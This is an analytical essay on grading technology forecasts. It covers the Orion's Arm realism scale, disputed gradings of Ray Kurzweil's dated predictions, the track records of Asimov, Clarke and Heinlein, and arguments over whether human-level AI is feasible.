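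De Blanc made an exception for level 4, which he thought depends on the implications of one powerful technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than on the sum of many. Yudkowsky's definition of the Singularity supports him. The example of the four technologies therefore doesn't apply to level 4, but a person who pictures a single future still has to include superintelligence or leave it out. If two people give it a 45% and a 55% chance of arriving by some date, only one of them will picture a future that contains it, even though they almost agree and should prepare for it in much the same way.

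## Orion's Arm and the grading of science fiction for realism

Science fiction writers have to decide whether each technology exists in their story, while a forecaster can give wormholes, for example, a 10% chance of existing one day. People who write about the same invented future also have to agree on what it contains.

M. Alan Kazlev, Donna Malcolm Hirsekorn, Bernd Helfert and Anders Sandberg founded Orion's Arm in 2000. The setting lies about ten thousand years in the future, when godlike superintelligences rule most of civilised space. Anyone can contribute to it, and many of the writers are transhumanists.

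### Which technologies the setting admits

Orion's Arm keeps a list of rules that every contribution must follow. Relativity, causality and the laws of thermodynamics hold, and nothing travels faster than light. Human-level AI and uploading are possible in the setting. Wormholes, which are tunnels through spacetime that join distant places, are also possible, but only the greatest superintelligences can build them.

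A ship in a wormhole never outruns the light beside it, but it reaches another star sooner than light travelling outside the wormhole. The causality rule therefore also means that nobody can arrange wormholes to visit their own past.

Orion's Arm called itself hard science fiction from the start, but its members struggled with the term and eventually settled on "hard but not diamond hard". Hard science fiction tries to stay within accepted science, and fans jokingly rank stories on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where diamond is at the top. With this phrase, members admitted that wormholes and a few other items were merely "not impossible". But readers disagreed about what "hard" meant, and many assumed that harder was better. In the 2013 forum post *OA*, a member proposed "radical hard science fiction" instead.

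That term comes from GURPS, a role-playing game whose rulebook *Ultra-Tech* describes several paths that future technology might take. Orion's Arm's *The OA Project* compares two of them. Conservative hard SF extrapolates cautiously from present knowledge and allows at most one or two speculative items. Radical hard SF includes every technology ever imagined in hard SF, plus a few more speculative ones. Each of these additions must be something that science has not ruled out and that a significant number of experts in the field seriously consider, even if others reject it.

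Members applied this test when they deleted "picotech" and "femtotech", machines that would manipulate matter on scales smaller than an atom, after deciding that they were not plausible in a hard science fiction setting. The test is a little stricter than Kahn and Wiener's, which required only one responsible opinion in favour.

But a technology can get a serious hearing partly because of its critics. Light and Matter's *Why Space Opera Won't Fly* points out that physicists have published plenty of papers on wormholes and warp drives in refereed journals. Some of the warp drive papers show that a particular design fails. A serious hearing is a reasonable standard for admitting a technology to a story, but it doesn't establish how probable the technology is.

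The word "radical" is also ambiguous. *Classifying Progress*, a post by someone building a different setting, uses it for stories that work out how AI, uploading and similar technologies would transform society. The post criticizes the GURPS categories for mixing up how plausible a technology is with how much it changes. Uploading would change a great deal without breaking any known law of physics, while a wormhole too small to carry anything but messages is far more doubtful and might change much less.

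### The realism scale

"Grading Science Fiction for Realism" sorts whole stories instead of single technologies. The scale is usually credited to Kazlev, who in a later article claims the idea of grading science fiction this way. lpetrich, in *Dimensions of Science Fiction*, copied its nine grades onto a physics forum. These are the five most realistic:

| Grade | Criterion | Technologies | Examples |
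|---|---|---|---|
| Present Day Tech | Nothing major that people have not already achieved | Basic space exploration; "no AI" | Technothrillers; Allen Steele's *Orbital Decay* |
| Ultra Hard, or Diamond Hard | Plausible developments of contemporary technologies, within known science | AI, limited nanotechnology, colonies on other planets | William Gibson; Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy |
| Very Hard | Plausible developments of "provocative contemporary ideas", within known laws | Assemblers, uploading, colonies around other stars | Greg Egan; Linda Nagata |
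| Plausibly Hard | Very speculative themes that may prove impossible, but that nobody has conclusively ruled out | Wormholes, drives without propellant, faster-than-light travel with time travel | Orion's Arm; Stephen Baxter's Xeelee stories |
| Firm | As realistic as the grades above, except for a few impossible plot devices | Faster-than-light travel without time-travel paradoxes | Isaac Asimov's Foundation series; Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* |

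The remaining four grades run from Medium, which includes *Dune*, down to Mushy Soft, which includes Godzilla.

The first three grades stay within the known laws of physics, so Kaku would have put their technologies in Class I. They differ in how far a technology is from present tools. AI is in Ultra Hard because engineers already had programs to improve, while uploading, which was still only an idea, is in Very Hard. Sorting technologies this way is close to judging their technical feasibility, which Kaku's classes don't do. From Plausibly Hard downwards, the grades depend on physics and, further down, on how carefully the writer has thought.

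It may seem odd that a story becomes more realistic by adding time travel. The reason is that relativity links it to faster-than-light travel. Suppose a signal travels at speed u and takes a time Δt to arrive. An observer moving in the same direction at speed v measures the time between sending and arrival as

$$\Delta t' = \Delta t\,\frac{1-uv/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where c is the speed of light. If u is ten times the speed of light, this time is negative for anyone moving at more than a tenth of the speed of light, so they find that the signal arrived before it left. A sufficiently fast ship could then send a reply that reached the sender before the original message went out. A writer who has the fast signals but not the paradoxes has ignored a consequence of the physics.

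The grades give little indication of timing, because Ultra Hard can cover both next year's products and projects that will take centuries. One member of the physics forum objected that Ultra Hard, a single step from the present, already included genetically engineered humans living on Mars. lpetrich gave the same grade to Clarke's novel about a space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground into orbit, and added that the rate of current development made such a cable possible "in the very near future", though nobody has built one.

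### When the next grade arrives

Present Day Tech excludes AI, and the next grade, Ultra Hard, includes it. A 2005 novel about a program that holds conversations and writes software would have been Ultra Hard when it was published. The same plot would now belong in Present Day Tech, even though the laws of physics haven't changed.

TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling devices, judges a work by the science of its own time, so a story still counts as hard if the theory behind it is later discredited. Kazlev, in *The Scale of Hardness in Science Fiction*, similarly describes some stories by Jules Verne and H. G. Wells as authentic hard SF when they were written, though absurd now. Kazlev adds that nanotechnology and uploading may not always count as hard either.

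Under this approach, every grade needs a date. "Ultra Hard in 2005" describes what a careful writer could defend in 2005, and it remains true whatever happens later. Without the date, a reader might think the technology still doesn't exist. Present Day Tech goes out of date fastest because its criterion refers to what people have achieved "today", while a grade that depends on the laws of physics changes only when physicists learn more about those laws.

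The scale also doesn't define AI. In a 2023 discussion on the Orion's Arm forum, *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, one member said that statistical systems could already pass the Turing test fairly reliably, meaning that people mistake them for humans in conversation, but denied that these systems were people. Another noted that the setting dates its first AI fully equal to a human mind to about 2050, and thought the real world was on track. If "AI" in the scale means a program that does mental work, it has clearly moved into Present Day Tech, but if it means a conscious mind, there is no agreed test for whether it has.

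Grades can also change without any new science. Kazlev's later article has a "half serious" scale from 0, for cartoons, to 10, for the real world. The older scale puts Baxter's Xeelee stories and Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* one grade above Asimov's Foundation series and Vinge's novels. The later one puts all four in grade 7, which allows a story a single unexplained device, such as a faster-than-light drive. Kazlev thought a perfect scale would score each story against a list of scientific dos and don'ts, but left that to someone with a lot of time.

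### Sorting devices by the minds that can understand them

Orion's Arm classifies the technology in its setting by how intelligent someone has to be to invent or copy it. High tech is the best that ordinary minds, those at roughly human level, can achieve unaided. Orion's Arm's *High Tech / Hitech* lists human-level AI, uploading, atomically precise manufacturing and basic starships. Superintelligences invent ultratech, but ordinary minds can build and maintain it given some help, and would probably have perfected it themselves after many centuries or millennia.

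In Orion's Arm, transapientech is the technology of transapients, the setting's word for superintelligences. Ordinary people cannot copy it however long they study it. The most advanced examples are supposed to be as incomprehensible to the lower superintelligences as a bicycle is to a beetle. Clarketech, named after Clarke's third law, is the part of transapientech that ordinary people can use without understanding it. Some characters make a living by hunting for abandoned pieces.

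According to Orion's Arm's *Transapientech / Godtech / Clarketech*, none of these devices breaks a physical law, so the labels describe the limits of minds rather than of nature. The claim that ordinary engineers cannot copy transapientech is also partly true by definition, because any device they manage to copy counts as having been high tech all along.

Clarke's law covers ignorance that study can cure. A medieval blacksmith could not have explained a telephone, but the blacksmith's descendants learned to make one. Orion's Arm goes further and assumes that some devices would remain mysterious however much an ordinary mind studied them. This may be true, but the telephone is not evidence for it, because people did learn how telephones work.

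### One assumption that supports many others

Superintelligence is also the project's main reason for admitting technologies at the edge of physics. In its account of itself, the project imagines thousands of years of research by trillions of beings brighter and better educated than any living human. It supposes that still greater minds are possible, and concludes that they might achieve things science has not "(yet!)" ruled out.

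This is a fair argument about engineering, since a superintelligence with thousands of years to work could probably find routes that humans would miss. But it could not build something that is physically impossible. Suppose wormholes have a 10% chance of being physically possible, and that if they are, humans would have a 1% chance of working out how to build them. The chance that humans ever build one is then 0.1%. A superintelligence that never misses a workable route would raise this to 10%, and more intelligence could not raise it further.

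Better physicists might also discover that wormholes are impossible. The setting's wormholes need negative energy, which is also the main problem with warp drives. Someone who expects future research to make wormholes look more likely should already think them more likely today, by the rule about averages that de Blanc applied to shock levels.

Orion's Arm repeatedly relies on superintelligence. In its *Progression of Technology in Terragen Civilisation*, minds two levels above humans learn to make magnetic monopoles, particles with only one magnetic pole, which no experiment has found. Minds at the third level make tiny wormholes, and those at the fourth make drives that need no propellant and wormholes wide enough for spaceships.

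Suppose that ten such technologies each have a 60% chance of existing if superintelligence does and no chance otherwise, and that superintelligence has a 50% chance. Each technology then has a 30% chance. If the ten were independent, the probability that none of them ever existed would be

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03.$$

Because they all depend on superintelligence, it is really

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^{10} \approx 0.50.$$

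Anyone who judged the ten items separately would be almost certain that at least one would arrive, but the chance is only about even. Drexler's forecasts for 2026 had the same weakness because most depended on assemblers.

Some of the technologies then support greater superintelligences. The project accepts the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, but lets its characters get around it with wormholes. Some of its largest minds consist of many star-sized computers linked by wormholes. The reasoning is not strictly circular, because the first builders of wormholes do not rely on them, but those larger minds are impossible if wormholes are.

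In December 2015 a newcomer to the forum argued, in *Greetings, but I think you are trying to do the impossible* (Cronos17, 2015), that authors cannot portray minds much cleverer than their own. The newcomer said they make up for this with "super toys", gadgets that usually appear without the earlier technologies they would need. One member replied that, by definition, nobody can understand technology more than one level above their own. Another said that the setting's advanced science came from reasonable speculation in the scientific literature.

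Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* favours futurism that shows a plausible engineering pathway to a technology without giving a date. Orion's Arm doesn't show such a pathway for its most advanced devices. It instead defines a mind that knows the pathway, which can keep the stories consistent but doesn't supply the missing steps.

### Fiction and a moving target

The project's first defence is that its work is fiction. In *Close Singularity?*, Mazanec (2024) asked the other members what they would do if superintelligence came within a decade or two, as many futurists expected. The setting's first superintelligences appear around 2319 (about year 350 in its calendar, which begins with the 1969 Moon landing). One member answered that the group was not trying to predict anything. Another said they would rewrite the setting, as they always did when real events contradicted it.

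This is a good answer to complaints about dates. When members discussed the *AI 2027* scenario in *AI forecast scenario* (terrafamilia, 2025), one member found little new in it by the standards of Orion's Arm except how soon everything happened. The project also keeps its history of the next hundred years deliberately fragmentary, partly because its editors don't want real events to make the setting look dated.

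The project's other defence is that what counts as hard science fiction changes over time. It suggests that hard science fiction written in the eighteenth century might have featured steam-driven mechanical horses and leather vacuum suits. People did later get powered vehicles and spacesuits, so the writer would have predicted the capabilities correctly but not the machines. The comparison excuses honest mistakes, but it also implies that some of the technologies in Orion's Arm will look just as quaint.

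The Orion's Arm setting changes more slowly than the science. Its *Forum Culture* explains that members seldom change an article because of one new paper and prefer to wait and see whether the result holds up. Removing an idea can take weeks of debate, and even then members would rather turn it into a myth or rumour in the story than delete it. A technology may therefore remain in the setting after members stop finding it plausible.

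## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions and the dispute over grading futurists

The contributors to Orion's Arm can rewrite their future when events contradict it. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor of a reading machine for blind people, has instead published hundreds of dated predictions, and many of those dates have passed. He says that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct or nearly correct. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022 and scored it at 7%.

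### How Kurzweil gets a date

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says that the capacity of information technology and the price of a given level of performance follow predictable exponential curves. When one kind of component reaches its limits, researchers develop another, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He thinks wars and recessions don't affect these curves. In Scientific American, he wrote that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

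Kurzweil turns the curve into a date by using the computing power of the human brain as a target, which he estimates at about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), says that $1,000 will buy this much computing around 2023 and one cent will buy it around 2037.

A fall from $1,000 to one cent is a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings in what a dollar buys. Kurzweil allows fourteen years for them, so each doubling takes about 0.84 years, or ten months. If his estimate of the brain is too low by a factor k, and d is the doubling time, the date moves back by

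$$\Delta t = d \log_2 k.$$

For a factor of 1,000, this is 0.84 × 9.97, or about 8.4 years, so a brain that needed 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second would move the date from 2023 to about 2031. The same error would delay the date by ten years in a Computerwoche timeline, where $1,000 buys 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2020 and a thousand times the power of a brain in 2030.

This is a strength of the method, because nobody knows the brain's capacity accurately. But the date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. If each doubling took two years, a thousandfold error would shift the date by twenty years, and even without that error the original date would be too early. Luu says that when Kurzweil was predicting faster improvement in computer chips, engineers already expected improvement to slow, and undergraduate courses taught this. A leading graphics card of late 2022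 cost about $1,600 and did some 80 trillion calculations a second at ordinary precision, or 50 trillion per $1,000. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was 200 times higher. At the lower precision that AI programs often use, the gap is perhaps a factor of 25.

The $1,000 budget is also a choice. AI companies now spend billions, and even $1 million could buy a thousand times as much computing, enough to match the brain about eight years earlier.

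Having enough hardware also doesn't by itself produce a mind. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical 2010 IEEE Spectrum article by science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain and build an AI that could pass as human by 2029. That is six to nine years after his dates for affordable hardware. The price curve doesn't show how long the reverse engineering should take.

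Kurzweil applies his law only to information technology. When critics noted that razors had gone from one blade to two to four and asked where the eight-blade razors were, he replied that razors are not (yet) an information technology. He does count medicine as one, because biologists can now read the genome. In a 2001 essay that Luu quotes, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it was not speeding up. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the same milestone by 2029, which was thirteen years away instead of ten. Given Albright's finding about computer forecasts, it matters a good deal which technologies Kurzweil counts as information technology.

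### The predictions for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's best-known predictions are that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes him saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

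He has also stated the 2029 prediction as a computer passing the Turing test. This is less demanding, since a program might fool judges in conversation but be unable to do many human jobs. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on the Turing test, with detailed rules for running it.

The dates have hardly changed since. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil kept 2029 for the Turing test, though he thought it would probably happen sooner, and 2045 for the Singularity. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he repeated the 2045 date that October but spoke of intelligence expanding a millionfold. On his own curve, the difference between a millionfold and a billionfold is eight to ten years. He kept the date anyway, so he presumably does not recalculate it each time. In 2026, according to TeamDay's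 podcast summary *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he still predicted human-level AI for 2029 and said that existing systems would not convince people.

### Three people's gradings

In October 2010, Kurzweil published his own grading of 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His accuracy figure of 86% combines the correct and "essentially correct" predictions. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter by his business partner Peter Diamandis, was still advertising this figure in 2026.

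Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions because he was dissatisfied with the gradings he found online. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine people graded them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia graded more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and 105 statements about 2019.

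Luu graded the predictions in a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure. Luu judged 59 of Kurzweil's predictions clear enough to grade and found 4 correct. Including a few doubtful items would bring the result to 7 correct out of 62, or 11%.

| Grading | Predictions | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Himself | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
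| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% true or weakly true; 46% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong, 2013 | The same 172 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% true or weakly true; 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 52% false; false or weakly false ahead by almost 3 to 1 |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for various years up to 2019 | Luu | 7% true |

Comparing 86% with 7% is a little unfair, because most of Luu's items are predictions for 2019, which Armstrong's volunteers also thought had gone badly. For 2009 alone, Kurzweil graded himself at 86% and the volunteers graded him at 42% or 30%, which is still a large gap for people grading the same chapter of the same book.

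### One prediction, strictly and leniently

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He graded this "essentially correct", citing small book-sized computers, a wrist computer, and the iPod nano, a music player that had a screen and was not much larger than a credit card.

Luu marked wrong a prediction, as paraphrased on Wikipedia, that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only book-sized computers had arrived, and the wording, which joined the sizes with "and", required all four. A grader who gave partial credit could award a quarter of a point for the book-sized computers, or half a point in total if the iPod also counted as a credit-card-sized computer.

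The choice of reading can produce almost any score. Suppose a forecaster makes many predictions with four parts each, and each part has a 60% chance of coming true, independently of the others. A strict grader, who requires all four parts, will pass

$$0.6^4 \approx 13\%$$

of the predictions. A very lenient grader, who accepts any one part, will pass

$$1-0.4^4 \approx 97\%.$$

Both graders agree on every fact. The strict one scores a prediction with three of its four parts correct no higher than one with none correct, while the lenient one lets a forecaster add bold details without risking a lower score. Scoring each part separately avoids both problems, but someone then has to decide what counts as a part.

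Kurzweil was also lenient about dates. He graded a prediction "essentially correct" when he expected it to come true within a year or two, so the grade was itself a forecast. Seventeen years after the date he gave, the rings on sale today, which track sleep and heart rate, generally have no screen.

He defends this leniency with a film he made, in which an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win the bet, but says his own vision would still be essentially right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a good reply to someone who says machines will never pass, but a weaker defence of his dates. Being four years early can ruin a company, and Kurzweil took up forecasting because he had concluded that most inventions fail through bad timing.

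Some of the disagreement is about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009, and he stood by it because manufacturers used them in image sensors and some other devices. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil calls a technology common once it is commercially available.

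### Splitting predictions and padding the list

In January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil said that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 102 (94%) were correct or essentially correct. Later that year he counted 147 predictions in the same book and scored 86%, so dividing the text more finely did not raise his score.

Splitting a prediction can help the forecaster in other cases. One of Armstrong's volunteers gave the example of two statements about 2009, that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and that local roads were still mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one out of two. The statement about local roads was almost certain to come true, however, and the pair is wrong if read as a single prediction.

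All the assessors of Kurzweil's 2019 predictions agreed that five statements were false. All five were about virtual reality or similar technology, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch. His excessive optimism about this one group of technologies therefore led to at least five false predictions.

Obvious predictions are harder to deal with. The statement about 2019 that assessors rated highest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Luu notes that Kurzweil's few successes were similarly safe, such as his predictions that the world economy would not collapse and that many people would use cochlear implants, which were already spreading slowly in 1999. IEEE Spectrum makes the same complaint about Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of information. By 1987,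 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

But many things seem obvious only afterwards, so it helps to know what other people expected at the time. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies marked like that would be a better guide to how hard the predictions were than anyone's judgement today. Without them, Armstrong's conclusion that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself seems about right for the 2009 predictions.

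Luu thinks even Armstrong's figures are too kind. About 12% of the votes on the 2019 predictions were "true", but that is a share of all votes, not of predictions. If one averages the votes on each prediction, with 1 for true and 5 for false, only 3 of the 105 round to "true", so Luu prefers 3% to 12%. However, averaging pulls scores towards the middle from both ends. By Luu's count, only 32 predictions (30%) averaged 4.5 or more and so rounded to "false", although 52% of the votes were "false". Averaging therefore makes Kurzweil look worse only if one reports the 3% without the 30%.

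Luu also objects that letting volunteers skip statements distorts the totals. This is a serious problem for the 2009 grading, which had only about three ratings per statement. It matters less for the 2019 grading, because most assessors graded all 105 statements, and excluding the four who skipped some does not noticeably change the result.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The dispute over Kurzweil is part of a larger one about whether anyone can predict much about technology decades ahead. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics told him that such long-range forecasts have a poor record. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to check. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports the results for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose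 them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, hoping to avoid picking forecasters for having been right.

Arb searched about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and excluded their stories. It scored each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 for common knowledge to 5 for one that no existing trend suggested. The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

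| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / ambiguous or near miss | 23 / 29 / 14 | 129 / 148 / 48 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
| Hit rate without the ambiguous group | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate if that group counts as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Hit rate for difficult predictions, without the ambiguous group | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by 1983. Karnofsky concluded that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, although they tend to state them with far too much confidence. He expected today's AI forecasters to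 do better, since they spend thousands of hours on the evidence and give probabilities.

Luu disagreed, partly because a near miss is still a miss and leaving near misses out makes the writers look more accurate. Counting them all as wrong lowers the three writers' combined hit rate from 44% to 37%, a noticeable but not decisive change. Vagueness is a bigger problem. Arb marked as correct a passage saying that computers "may well" help people to be creative, which nothing could have refuted, and another saying that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu would not have scored the first at all and did not count predictions that an existing trend would grow somewhat.

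Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery: "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb read this as a forecast of commercial trips to the planets and marked it wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong thought Heinlein meant only that the technology would be ready if somebody funded it, which would arguably make him right. Another reader doubted that the Big Three were a neutral selection, because writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly were less likely to join them.

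Luu's own survey started from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and the best of those with gradable predictions scored 10%. Michio Kaku, who bases his three classes of impossibility on physics, scored 3% for roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. Luu then looked for better forecasters among people remembered for having been right, and admits that this may have biased the comparison. One of them, the engineer Steve Yegge, scored 50% for nine predictions about computing, mostly five to ten years ahead. Luu thinks a more generous grader would have given him seven or eight out of nine. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject in detail, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything.

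Luu therefore doubts that stating probabilities makes the new AI forecasts much better than the old ones. One report that Karnofsky relied on gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2055. According to Luu, the probability that such AI will ever arrive ranges from 34% to 88% in the report's model, depending mostly on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and the report's estimate of that price decline was little more than a guess. Kurzweil's dates depend on the same decline. The report's probabilities still improve on his single years, because readers can see how much the answer changes with the price of computing.

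Luu and Karnofsky are partly asking different questions. Luu asks whether to believe a particular forecast, and a 40% hit rate is a good reason not to. Karnofsky asks whether such forecasts deserve any attention. Getting 40% of his predictions right shows real foresight on Asimov's part if most people in 1964 would have given them a 10% chance, but not if they would have given them a 50% chance, and nobody asked people at the time.

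### Whether futurists judge feasibility better than timing

Kurzweil is often described as right about which technologies will emerge but wrong about when. *Futurism's Track Record*, a short discussion post from 2014, similarly claims that futurists in general have been far more accurate than educated opinion about what will be technically feasible, at least when they respect known physics, but are often too optimistic about dates. It adds that they show little ability to foresee a technology's social effects or which products will sell.

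There is little evidence for this. The post calls its conclusions "impressions" from tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention. It has no dataset and suggests that someone survey the subject systematically, perhaps for a doctoral thesis. For technologies not yet shown to be feasible or infeasible, it relies on the trend in expert opinion. In 2014 it counted human-level AI in the futurists' favour because more intellectuals believed in it than in 1955. That guess now looks good, but a trend in opinion is weak evidence about whether a machine can be built.

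The comparison is also biased towards feasibility. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2009 fails if it doesn't exist by the end of that year, but a forecast that it is feasible has no deadline, so it can succeed at any later time and almost never fails. Even a futurist who picked physically possible technologies at random would eventually seem better at predicting feasibility than timing.

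Some of the evidence supports this, including Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that many of Kurzweil's software predictions for 2019, such as translation apps and live captions for deaf people, had come true only in the previous few years. Kurzweil also expected neural networks and genetic algorithms to be widely used by 2019, though few people in 1999 would have bet on either. Neural networks are now widely used but genetic algorithms are not, so Luu, who reads the prediction strictly, marks it wrong.

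Arb's scores give some support to the claim about social effects. Excluding the ambiguous group, 51% of the three writers' predictions about what technology could do were right, compared with 35% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. But these scores cannot separate feasibility from timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb usually assigned one based on the same author's dated predictions.

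Grading Kurzweil's 2009 list again in 2029 would show how many of his misses were merely early. His score would almost certainly rise, because most of the predictions stay true once they become true. The rest would be harder to grade. He expected carbon nanotube lattices to be the main computing material by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon. They may switch one day, or nanotubes may prove too hard to manufacture, or silicon may remain good enough that nobody pays for the change.

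## Human-level AI: why the labels are hard to apply

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is still ahead, so nobody can judge it right or wrong yet. Other people have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and for most of that time there was little to compare their predictions with. AI systems now do a good deal of human mental work, but this has not made claims about them easier to label. Most researchers accept that human-level AI is physically possible, so the label "physically possible" excludes very little. The predicted dates depend on which abilities a forecaster includes in the definition, and small changes in the wording of a question can move the answers by decades.

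### The brain as an existence proof

The brain is a physical system that does human mental work, so human-level AI is physically possible if a machine can carry out the brain's processes or get the same results another way. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a plan to scan a brain in detail and simulate it, while Clarke expected engineers to find other ways to do the same work.

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject both approaches in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their objection is mathematical and doesn't appeal to souls or, as Roger Penrose's does, to undiscovered physics. A computer can only follow an explicit procedure, so making it behave like some system requires a mathematical model of that system. Such models work well for planets and electric circuits, whose parts and forces stay the same. The brain changes as it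 works, constantly takes in energy, and responds to a context that never repeats exactly. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can write a model of the brain good enough to replace it. They think learning from data fails too, because it needs examples that represent future cases, and a constantly changing system doesn't supply them.

Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody can model a particular brain accurately, but that isn't enough to support their conclusion. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, yet they can simulate an atmosphere that produces realistic storms. Likewise, a machine doesn't have to predict what a particular person would say in order to say something equally sensible. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that engineers understand storms and flight well enough to model them but have no comparable theory of intelligence. That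 is a good reason to expect difficulty, but people have often built things that worked before they had a theory of them.

Later evidence has also weakened their main example. In a 2019 paper they argued that computers cannot pass the Turing test, because each remark in a conversation changes what the next one can mean. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A longer test might be harder, but the result shifts the dispute to how long a machine can keep up a conversation.

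The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) made a different argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They allow that human-level AI may be possible in principle, but say they have proved that nobody can get there in practice by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She has to produce a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way more often than chance:

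$$P\big(A(s) \in B_s\big) \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon.$$

Here s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ contains the human-like behaviours for that situation, and ε is a small margin. Van Rooij and her colleagues showed that a fast method for this task would also solve an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. If they are right, the time needed would grow beyond any practical limit as the situations became more complicated.

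The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), identifying an unjustified assumption in the proof about how situations and behaviours are distributed. The proof requires the learning method to cope with almost any distribution, while an engineer needs it to work only on the behaviour of actual people, which may be highly structured. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the patterns that a particular learning system learns most easily.

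Chip designers rely on the same distinction. Checking a circuit can involve an NP-hard problem, yet their software routinely handles cases with millions of variables because real circuits are not the hardest ones possible. Language models likewise predict what people will write far more often than chance. Van Rooij and her colleagues call existing AI systems "decoys", so they wouldn't accept this as human-like cognition. But their formula requires only a small margin over chance. If a system that exceeds it by a wide margin still doesn't count, the disagreement is about the definition, which the theorem can't settle.

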